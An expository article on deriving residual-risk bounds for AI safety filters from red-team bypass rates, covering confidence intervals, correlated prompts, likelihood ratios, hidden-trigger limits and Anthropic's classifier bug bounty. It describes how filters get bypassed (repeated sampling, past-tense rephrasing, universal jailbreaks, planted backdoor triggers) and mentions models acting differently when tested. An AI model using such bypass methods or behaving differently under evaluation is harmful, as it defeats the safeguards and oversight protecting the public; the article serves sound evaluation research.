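# Using adversarial evaluation results to bound the residual risk of AI safety filters

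## What a bypass rate measures and what a risk bound needs

A safety filter is a classifier or rule that blocks harmful inputs to an AI model, or harmful outputs from it, independently of the model's own training to refuse. This model, called the generator, produces text, images, audio or video. Developers test their filters by adversarial prompt search, in which people or programs look for prompts that the filter should block but doesn't. The search yields a bypass rate, the share of attempts that got past the filter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical evidence. But deriving a risk bound from a bypass rate takes a little arithmetic and several assumptions, and the bound depends mostly on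 the assumptions.

### Filters, generators and the harm that remains

Filters differ in how they are built and where they sit. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes small classifiers trained for the job, language models tuned to apply a fixed list of prohibited content, and general-purpose language models given written instructions on what to block. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe an arrangement they expect leading AI companies to use. An input filter checks every request, then rejects and logs the harmful ones. The remaining requests go to the generator, which may also refuse them. An output filter then checks the request and answer together and can block the answer.

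An attacker has to get past every filter in the chain and obtain a usable output. The attack success rate counts only the attempts that do both, so on the same set of attempts it can't be higher than the bypass rate of any single filter, and it may be far lower.

A filter that blocks every request has a bypass rate of zero but is useless. Jawad and colleagues therefore treat filter design as the problem of letting through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a chosen level. Anyone quoting a bypass rate should also quote the share of harmless requests blocked, since a developer can always lower the bypass rate by making the filter stricter, which blocks more harmless requests.

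Residual risk is the harm still to be expected once the filters are in place:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

*Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) uses a shorter definition of risk, the probability of damage times its expected size. Clymer and colleagues likewise define risk as expected large-scale harm and compare it with a threshold.

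A filter test informs only the middle factor, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, a thousand attempts a year produce about five successes and a million produce about five thousand, but a red-team exercise can't predict how many attempts there will be. The number of attempts also depends on the filter, because some blocked users try again and others give up. Harm per success ranges from a rude paragraph to severe harm. If skilled attackers succeed more often and do more damage per success, multiplying the three averages understates the total, so the developer has to calculate the product for each group of attackers and add the results. For the middle factor, Clymer and colleagues instead measure the hours it takes to evade the safeguards, and they then need a separate model to convert those hours into harm.

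### Three readings of one search result

Suppose a developer uses a red team, meaning people or programs that look for failures, to test a filter, and 6 of the team's 2,000 attempts get through. What has the developer learned?

Six prompts that bypassed the filter show, at a minimum, that it can fail and how. They are on file, so anyone can rerun them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". It needs no statistics, but it also doesn't show how often the filter fails. The six prompts would prove the same thing if the team had needed two million attempts to find them.

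Six successes in 2,000 attempts is a success rate of 0.3% per attempt. According to Kaur, such a rate depends on the model under test, the search procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the system stays the same. A team with another week for testing, or with a stricter judge (the person or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful), would have reported a different rate, even if neither team made a mistake.

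People usually want to forecast what share of real attackers' attempts will succeed next year. The 0.3% figure can serve as that forecast only if those attackers resemble the red team or do worse than it.

The success rate of the best attack a red team finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, which is the highest success rate over every strategy anyone could use. The team tried only some of those strategies, and an untried one could succeed more often. Further searching can only raise the lower bound, and an upper bound requires a proof about the filter itself. A team that tries fifty strategies and reports the highest measured rate has also partly selected for luck, so it should rerun the best strategy on fresh prompts before quoting its rate.

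Klemenc and Trittenbach work through a case of this kind, an upload filter that is supposed to catch copyrighted images. Adding random noise to images and counting misclassifications would underestimate the filter's failure rate, because real adversaries use optimisation methods to find small changes that flip its decision. They propose simulating the adversary by taking the images an attacker would care about, running every attack on an agreed list against each one, keeping the smallest change that works, and counting how often a human checker would miss it. The resulting estimate is unbiased only for that list of attacks, so the developer has to repeat the exercise when somebody publishes a better one.

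### The assumption behind every forecast

Forecasting attackers' success rate from a red-team test relies on two inequalities. The attackers' success rate is at most the red team's true success rate, and the red team's true rate is at most an upper confidence bound calculated from the test. Statistical methods justify only the second inequality. The first assumes that the red team is at least as able as the attackers.

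Clymer and colleagues explicitly claim that individual red-team members are more competent on average than individual novice misusers, have competitive resources and have good incentives. They add that the red team should have at least the same access and options as those misusers. They define novices as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. Their argument therefore doesn't cover a well-funded criminal group, and they don't claim that it does.

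Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) addresses the opposite concern, that a bad actor might put in much more effort than the testers, by giving the red team extra advantages. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two don't share blind spots. The document doesn't specify how large an advantage would make up for a given shortfall in effort, and it acknowledges that relating the difficulty of an attack to overall risk needs more research.

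Average competence is probably the weaker part of the assumption. A red team might have fifty members and a month, while the attackers might number in the thousands, have years, and copy from each other, so a prompt that works for one could spread to the rest. Clymer and colleagues accept that safeguards can weaken as the pool of adversaries grows, and have their hypothetical developer keep the red team searching after release and monitor social media and black markets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also recommends that developers state which threat actors they have in mind and what they assume about them, and that they reassess their safeguards regularly as new attacks develop. The assumption may therefore be reasonable for novices on the day of release but false three months later.

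The system also has to behave in testing as it will in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This problem affects the generator more than the filter, but an attack success rate depends on both.

### The bound from a clean test

Now for the inequality that statistics can supply. Take n attempts, each independent of the others and each with the same unknown chance p of getting through. The chance that the filter stops all of them is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be very surprising. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a chance of exactly 5%:

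(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces its formal statement to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 95% confidence level means that, over many repeated tests, at least 95% of the bounds calculated this way would be at or above the true rate.

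The textbook margin of error is no use here because it depends on the observed rate, and with no failures the result is zero plus or minus zero. Drug safety researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, an article on trials with few or no adverse events, recommends the exact binomial calculation for both cases.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful prompts, has 520 entries. If a filter stops all 520, the formula gives an upper bound on the bypass rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%, which Kaur also expresses as roughly one in 174. A test with no observed failures is therefore compatible with up to about 570 bypasses per 100,000 attempts of the same kind, though press releases tend to include only the zero-failure result.

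The 570 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on this situation, warns that 95% upper bounds may backfire when analysts use them in later risk or decision calculations. Multiplying pessimistic estimates of the success rate, the number of attempts and the harm per success gives a figure that is far more pessimistic than any of them and has no stated confidence level. The paper recommends putting existing knowledge into a prior distribution and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation. That is better in principle, although two developers with different priors will report different risks from the same test. A test that finds no bypasses can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the result shifts the odds between two stated failure rates.

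Most tests find some failures, and the Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any count. For k failures in n attempts, the one-sided upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. Jawad and colleagues give it in the form that software uses, the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With k = 0, this reduces to the formula above. On 520 prompts, a single failure raises the bound from 0.57% to about 0.91%, and five failures raise it to about 2.0%. For the red team with 6 successes in 2,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.59%, roughly twice the observed rate.

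These intervals are wide at common dataset sizes. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that attack datasets typically hold 100 to 500 prompts. They calculate that 75 successes out of 150 give a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, and they expect the real uncertainty to be larger because new real-world prompts may not resemble the benchmark.

Reports should also name the interval they use. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of whether planted instructions can hijack AI agents that manage computer networks, reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios with one safeguard in place, and an upper limit of 1.58%. That limit comes from the two-sided Wilson interval, which is approximate. The one-sided formula used here gives 1.24% for the same data. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader comparing one developer's 1.58% with another's 1.24% would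 wrongly conclude that the systems differ. A sample with no harmful outputs also gives a lower limit of zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so a clean test can never show that some risk remains.

The number of trials without a bypass needed to support an upper bound is inversely proportional to that bound. A bound of 1% takes 299 trials, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and one in a million takes about 3 million. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. At a minute per attempt, 3 million attempts would take 50,000 hours of human work, and a single bypass would raise the bound by more than half. Programs can make attempts much faster, but those attempts tend to resemble each other, and the formula then no longer applies.

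The test prompts must also be a random sample from the attempts that the forecast is about. Kaur considers a filter that fails only on a narrow class of prompts, which hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of what attackers send. The test finds no failures, yet almost every real attack succeeds. Without an assumption linking the distribution of test prompts to that of real attacks, a clean test places no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

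The other condition is that the developer must not have picked the filter by its score on these same prompts. Jawad and colleagues account for selection with the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among all the candidates. If a developer tries 20 versions of a filter on the 520 prompts and ships one with no failures, the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.0025, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.15%. If each new version is made to fix the failures of the last, this correction is not enough, and the developer needs either fresh prompts or a method that limits what each round of testing reveals.

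### When the prompts are related

Independence is the condition that tests violate most often. People write attack prompts in families, such as one template filled with ten different requests or one request paraphrased ten ways. If the filter recognises the template, it will probably block all ten prompts, so the last nine blocks add little evidence beyond the first.

Survey statisticians have a standard measure for this. The design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it after the statistician Leslie Kish, is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have under simple random sampling. For families of equal size m it is approximately

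design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that lies between families as opposed to within them. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. At ρ = 0 every prompt counts in full. At ρ = 1 each family counts once, the limiting case that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also describes for groups of related test questions.

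Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. If none of them bypasses the filter, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/95, or about 3.2% (3,200 bypasses per 100,000 attempts), compared with 0.57% when all 520 prompts are treated as independent.

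Kaur cautions against stopping there. The effective sample size is an approximation built to get the variance right, and the Clopper-Pearson method expects a whole number of genuinely independent trials. The more principled route is a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own bypass rate and those rates follow a beta distribution around the overall average μ. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that a family of ten comes out clean is

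(1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3) … (1 − μ/10)

Raising this to the 52nd power, setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for μ gives about 2.0%. The result is lower than 3.2% because a family of ten related prompts is worth nearly three independent prompts for finding at least one failure, but fewer than two for estimating an average.

| Treatment of 520 prompts with no failures | 95% upper bound | Compatible bypasses per 100,000 attempts |
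|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.57% | about 570 |
| 52 families, ρ = 0.5, beta-binomial | 2.0% | about 2,000 |
| 52 families, ρ = 0.5, effective sample size | 3.2% | about 3,200 |
| 52 families, ρ = 1 | 5.6% | about 5,600 |

The developer can't tell from the clean test whether 0.5 is a realistic correlation, because 520 identical outcomes contain no information about how outcomes cluster, and has to use a value from an earlier run that had failures or assume a high one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when language models rated the same item ten times, so the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Ten ratings of one item are more alike than ten prompts from one template, so these correlations are probably at the high end for attack prompts. They still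 show that correlation can remove most of a sample's effective size.

Repeated sampling makes the confusion worse. Kaur's example comes from the documentation for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts, 1,640 in all, and 4 of the prompts produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response matters for deployment because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

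Adaptive search is the extreme case. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. If ten such campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that an eleventh succeeds is about 26%. Counting their thousand probes as a thousand trials would give 0.3%. Kaur calls this miscount the most likely way to misapply the statistics in the evaluator's favour.

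### When two rates can be compared

Developers also use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that this year's filter beats last year's. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in January 2026 that many such claims compare numbers that don't measure the same thing. They treat a success rate as an estimate, so comparing two systems means comparing the quantities their success rates estimate. To define such a quantity, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, how individual tries count toward it, which population of harmful goals the test prompts represent, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information.

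A comparison of reported rates is meaningful only if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities be comparable, and measurement validity requires that each rate actually measure its quantity. The paper's analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a comparison that no sample size would make meaningful.

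Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one against the same model. For the new attack, the researchers drew 392 answers to each harmful prompt, 8 under each of 49 sampling settings, and counted a success if the judge classed the most harmful-looking answer as harmful. For the established attack they drew one answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested Llama 2, an old and openly available model, using harmful prompts with no attack applied. They sampled each prompt 50 times at a setting that makes answers more varied, and 83% of the prompts succeeded. The best of 17 attack methods in another study had scored 88% on that model. Chouldechova and colleagues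 acknowledge that these figures are not strictly comparable either, because the two studies used different judges, but the sophisticated attack seems to add little to what repeated sampling achieves without it.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that models that look robust on one try can fail rapidly over many, and that the ranking of attack methods can reverse as the number of tries grows. A bypass rate is therefore nearly useless for ranking filters unless the number of tries is stated.

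Validity also fails in more mundane ways. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that a published study had classed as prohibited political content. They found one clear violation of the provider's policy, seven borderline cases and two prompts that plainly broke no rule, so answering those two does not make a model unsafe. Judges also make mistakes, and a judge that errs more often on one system's outputs can make two equally safe systems look different. Beyer and colleagues found that one attack's success rate against one model ranged from 71% to 85% depending on reasonable choices of prompt formatting, numerical precision and character filtering.

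A fair comparison of two filters needs the same harmful goals, the same number of tries, the same generator behind each filter, and a judge whose errors the evaluator has checked on both. A developer who only wants to bound the risk of one filter can skip the matching requirements. Evaluators who want to compare filters have to plan for them in advance. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often leave the definition of success ambiguous and that repairs after the fact are often infeasible without very detailed logs, so they ran new experiments instead of reanalysing old ones.

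## A test of 520 prompts with no failures

A developer runs a filter against the 520 AdvBench prompts and nothing gets through. Bypass rates up to the upper bound of 0.57% are still plausible, but before release people usually want to know how much more confident they should now be that the filter is good enough. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that red-teaming as currently practised can't quantify risk. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur disputes verdicts of this kind, arguing that a clean test does provide a calculable amount of evidence, which depends mainly on how rare the failures are.

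Kaur is the preprint's only author and claims no mathematical novelty for it. The formulas are short enough to check by hand, and the main figures follow from them, but in a few summaries Kaur claims more than the figures support.

### How far a clean test should move belief

Kaur compares two hypotheses about the failure rate, the share of prompts that end in a harmful output (for a filter tested alone, the share that get past it). Under the hypothesis of elevated risk the rate is p_u, and under the hypothesis of acceptable risk it is some lower value p_s. The chance that n independent prompts all come out clean is (1 − p_u)^n in one case and (1 − p_s)^n in the other. Dividing one by the other gives

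likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the odds of elevated risk after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

This example compares an elevated failure rate of 0.1% with an acceptable rate of 0.05%. Kaur chose the factor of two because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most commonly claim. With 520 prompts, the chance of no failures is 59% at the elevated rate and 77% at the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 44%. A test with no failures is almost no evidence here because it was the likely result at either rate.

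If both rates are ten times higher, a clean test has a 0.5% chance at the elevated rate of 1% and a 7.4% chance at the acceptable rate of 0.5%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.073, and the same person's probability that the rate is elevated should fall from 50% to about 7%.

### How many prompts a claim needs

A developer can run the calculation backwards before testing. To bring the likelihood ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, the test needs

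n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]

When failure rates are small and p_s is half of p_u, the required number of clean prompts is close to 2 ln(1/τ)/p_u. At an elevated rate of 1%, shifting the odds twofold (τ = 0.5) requires 138 clean prompts and shifting them tenfold (τ = 0.1) requires 458, both within AdvBench's 520. If the failure rates are ten times lower, the test needs about ten times as many prompts.

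| Shift in the odds towards acceptable risk | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How large a shift is enough? Kaur derives the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds of elevated risk)

where L is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. A regulator who puts L at 100 and starts from even odds needs a hundredfold shift, or 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1%. A regulator with the same costs who already favours acceptable risk by ten to one needs only a tenfold shift, or 458. The two could therefore disagree about releasing a system that had passed 520 prompts, and neither would have made a mistake.

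The required test eventually becomes too large to run, and Kaur puts the practical limit at 100,000 independent trials. A test of that size can't detect even a twofold shift if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 72,000 attempts. For a category of harm in this range, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. The preprint doesn't claim that any particular category is in this range, since the underlying rates for the most dangerous ones are contested and mostly unmeasured.

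A budget of a million independent trials would lower the boundary to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and requiring a hundredfold shift on the original budget would raise it to 9.2 × 10⁻⁵. Kaur does not derive the figure of 100,000, so the boundary is best read as a guide to how much testing is needed to support a claim at a given failure rate.

### When one failure outweighs a clean test

Suppose instead that one of the 520 prompts gets through. The chance of exactly one failure is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), so the likelihood ratio becomes

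(p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n−1)

For a single failure, the likelihood ratio between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% is 1.54. Kaur compares the two results by taking logarithms to base 2, which gives the evidence in bits. Each bit doubles or halves the odds. The single failure gives 0.63 bits of evidence and the clean test gives 0.38, so the failure is stronger evidence.

With 520 prompts, a clean test and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is 1.33 × 10⁻³, and either one shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.4. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test only below that rate. As failures get rarer, a clean test becomes nearly certain under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio approaches 1, while a single failure remains about twice as likely at the elevated rate, so its ratio approaches 2. At higher rates, a system with elevated risk should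 fail several times in 520 prompts, so a clean test would be surprising.

Kaur's headline example is that at an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is misleading because at that rate both results are evidence for acceptable risk. The expected number of failures is 5.2 at the elevated rate and 2.6 at the acceptable one. A single failure is fewer than either, so it shifts the odds about sevenfold in the system's favour. As Kaur notes elsewhere in the preprint, a single failure counts against the system only when the elevated rate is below 2.67 × 10⁻³. A clean result outweighs such a failure only in the narrow range of elevated rates between 1.33 × 10⁻³ and 2.67 × 10⁻³.

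### What a failed attack campaign shows

These formulas apply to a fixed list of prompts. For adaptive search, where a whole campaign counts as one trial, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with q₁, the probability that the campaign succeeds against a system with elevated risk, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

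A campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 shifts the odds ninefold when it fails. Fixed prompts, at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much. Skilled attackers can therefore provide evidence much more efficiently than a longer list of prompts, provided the attackers rarely succeed against acceptable systems.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, a failed campaign divides the odds of elevated risk by only 1.5. Five independent failures divide them by 7.6, still less than one failure of the more selective campaign. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence. A success multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀, which is 9 for the selective campaign and 1.06 for the unselective one. A 90% attack success rate alone is therefore weak evidence about which kind of system the attackers faced. A campaign might be unselective because a lenient judge counts harmless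 outputs as harmful, or because the search runs so long that it succeeds against any system.

Kaur invented these probabilities to show how the formula behaves, and real ones are hard to obtain. Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a reference system known to have the weakness. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their red teams break them. For a filter, a developer could deliberately weaken a copy and give it to the red team without saying which copy it was. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. If nobody has one, a cautious upper limit on q₀ still gives a lower limit on the evidence. If the target model behaves better when it detects a test, the control also makes the red team look more effective than it is against that target.

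A table caption in the preprint wrongly gives the difference in evidence between a selective and an unselective procedure as two orders of magnitude. The table lists 3.17 bits for one selective campaign and 2.92 bits for five unselective ones, so the difference per campaign is about fivefold.

### Eight suites measured by size

Kaur then audits eight widely used test suites against these requirements. Kaur takes only the number of prompts from each suite, assumes the failure rates, and doesn't assess the quality of the prompts.

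Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to bound a failure rate at 1%, but none has the roughly 3,000 needed for 0.1%. A system that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, with no failures 73% of the time. It would pass AdvBench 59% of the time and the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, 12% of the time.

Comparing two systems takes far more data than bounding one. An evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting that difference ranges from 15% to 59%, and it is 23% with AdvBench. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a new filter's bypass rate is below 1% but almost no evidence that it is lower than the old filter's.

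The suites also measure different things, as Kaur acknowledges. The largest, SafetyBench, is a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too often. Neither is a search for harmful outputs. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can support even a hundredfold shift at a rate of 1%, but that requires 915 prompts, and of the suites Kaur names in the text, only SafetyBench has that many.

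The preprint also says benchmarks are "three orders of magnitude" too small for rare harms, which is true only for the most demanding claims. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, SafetyBench would need to be 66 times larger to support a claim of a twofold shift, and AdvBench would need to be 1,771 times larger to support a claim of a hundredfold shift.

Outsiders can rarely do this arithmetic for a real product. Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which leading developers describe their models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of failures and trials. None of the nine gave the information needed to judge how strongly the trials were related.

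### Testing the assumptions

The independence assumption matters most. Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, as in the earlier example of related prompts. Under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends, a test with no failures would shift the odds toward a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 2.1, compared with 14 for independent prompts. AdvBench would then no longer support a claim of a tenfold shift.

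Kaur's boundary also holds only for a given scoring rule. A stricter judge, who counts borderline answers as failures too, can make a category of harm testable when it was previously too rare. Kaur treats this as the only way to move a category across the boundary without more trials or a better search procedure. But a test with no failures is then evidence about borderline answers, and someone has to argue separately that a system which seldom gives borderline answers also seldom gives catastrophic ones.

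The likelihood ratio compares only two exact bypass rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, though nobody believes that a filter's rate must be one or the other. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the choice of acceptable rate hardly matters, because 520 clean prompts would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.7 even if the acceptable filter never failed. If the elevated rate is 1%, the choice matters a great deal, because the shift is 14-fold against a filter that fails half as often and 186-fold against a perfect one. The elevated rate at which a single failure and a clean test carry equal weight also rises, from 0.13% to about 0.25%, if the acceptable rate is a tenth of the elevated one. A developer who is unsure about the rate can average the chance of a clean test over a range of plausible values under each hypothesis, but then has to defend the ranges.

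A fourth assumption is that the test prompts represent the prompts the filter receives in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other three to three and a half times as much as they resembled the real queries. This shows that the suites don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent real attacks, which could be just as different from ordinary use. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

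Other evidence suggests that the link often fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms appear only in use. It also cites research in which merely rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safety training. A test suite written entirely in the present tense could record no failures and still miss that weakness.

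### Failures that depend on a hidden context

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint from February, derives lower limits on a test's error when dangerous inputs are rare in testing and common in use. "Black-box" means that the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. One of the preprint's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all winter.

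For each input, the system computes a hidden variable that is 0 or 1 and may affect its output. An input is a trigger if its hidden variable is 1. The hidden variable is unobservable if the unsafe system's outputs are identical to a safe system's on every input that isn't a trigger. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of the inputs in use, with δ larger than ε. L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

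A passive evaluator draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and then estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, for either the safe system or the unsafe one, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The proof compares the two systems, whose true risks differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. The chance that the test contains no trigger is at least (1 − ε)^m. If it contains none, the results look the same for both systems, so the evaluator can only guess, and the estimate falls on the wrong side half the time. The published limit could be tightened by changing the 4 in the formula to a 2, because when the results can't distinguish the two systems, any estimate is off by at least δL/2 on average across them.

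Suppose that triggers make up one in 10,000 test prompts and 20% of prompts in use, and that every trigger leads to harm and no other prompt does. A test of 520 prompts has a 95% chance of missing every trigger. If it does, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, but the failure rate in use is 20%. Srivastava's limit on the expected error is 4.7 percentage points. The evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger.

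An adaptive evaluator can choose each input in the light of earlier answers, and the corresponding limit is much weaker:

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

To prove it, Srivastava picks the trigger set at random, so that every new input has the same chance ε of being a trigger whatever the evaluator has learned so far. The evaluator therefore gains nothing by choosing inputs cleverly, and has at most an mε chance of finding a trigger in m queries. But such a trigger set also covers on average only a share ε of the inputs in use. The safe and unsafe systems therefore differ in risk by only εL on average, so confusing them causes only a small error in the risk estimate. In the example above, the limit drops from 4.7 percentage points to about 0.002.

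According to the preprint's abstract, no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate deployment risk when the expected number of triggers in the test is small. This is too strong for adaptive evaluators, because the bound rules out only very precise estimates. Srivastava gets a large gap for them by adding the cryptographic assumption that some function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever holds the key can make every input in deployment a trigger, while an evaluator without it will almost never find one. The result fails if the evaluator can compute the function in the forward direction. It fits a deliberately planted backdoor better than an ordinary weakness in a filter.

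Srivastava says the proofs concern worst-case systems built for the purpose and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The later parts of the preprint also contain errors. One proof still includes an abandoned attempt at the calculation, and an extension to partly observable triggers uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Neither error affects the two limits given here.

Srivastava also considers evaluators who can inspect a system's internals with a probe that detects the hidden variable. By the preprint's formula, estimating the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 39,000 samples from real use, even with a perfect probe. An evaluator who could score the outputs of such samples could reach the same precision without a probe by averaging the scores of only 738 of them. The data from real use is therefore more valuable than the probe,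 but a developer mostly lacks it before release.

Safety filters may face a version of the hidden-context problem that needs no secret key. If one prompt in 10,000 is a trigger, a red team that tries 520 unrelated prompts has about a 5% chance of finding one. Attackers who together make 100,000 such attempts will almost certainly find one, and once it spreads, triggers will make up a far larger share of attack traffic than of the test. Srivastava's adaptive limit doesn't cover this case because it assumes the inputs in use are fixed before anyone starts searching.

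## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under thousands of hours of attack

A fixed list of prompts poorly represents attackers who learn from each blocked attempt and share what works. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has repeatedly paid people to attack its filters as such attackers would, for thousands of hours in total. These campaigns have no natural number of trials, so their results bound the rate of successful attacks per hour of work or per query.

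### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter placed around Claude, both language models trained to classify text. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. Anthropic had a model without safety training write requests and answers in each category, then translated, reworded and disguised them the way known attacks do, and trained the filters on the results. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new training data.

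The output filter scores the answer while the generator is still writing it, and stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold.

Anthropic's main concern is the universal jailbreak, a reusable strategy that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a few scattered answers are of limited use. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all of ten independent steps is 0.6%. That calculation doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, because the strategy that works at one step also works at the others.

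### The bug bounty

Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne, a company that organises paid security testing. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to find one strategy to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against the details that an unguarded model typically gives, and passed answers that scored at least half as high as that model's.

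Over two months the participants put in more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. Under a stricter rule, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

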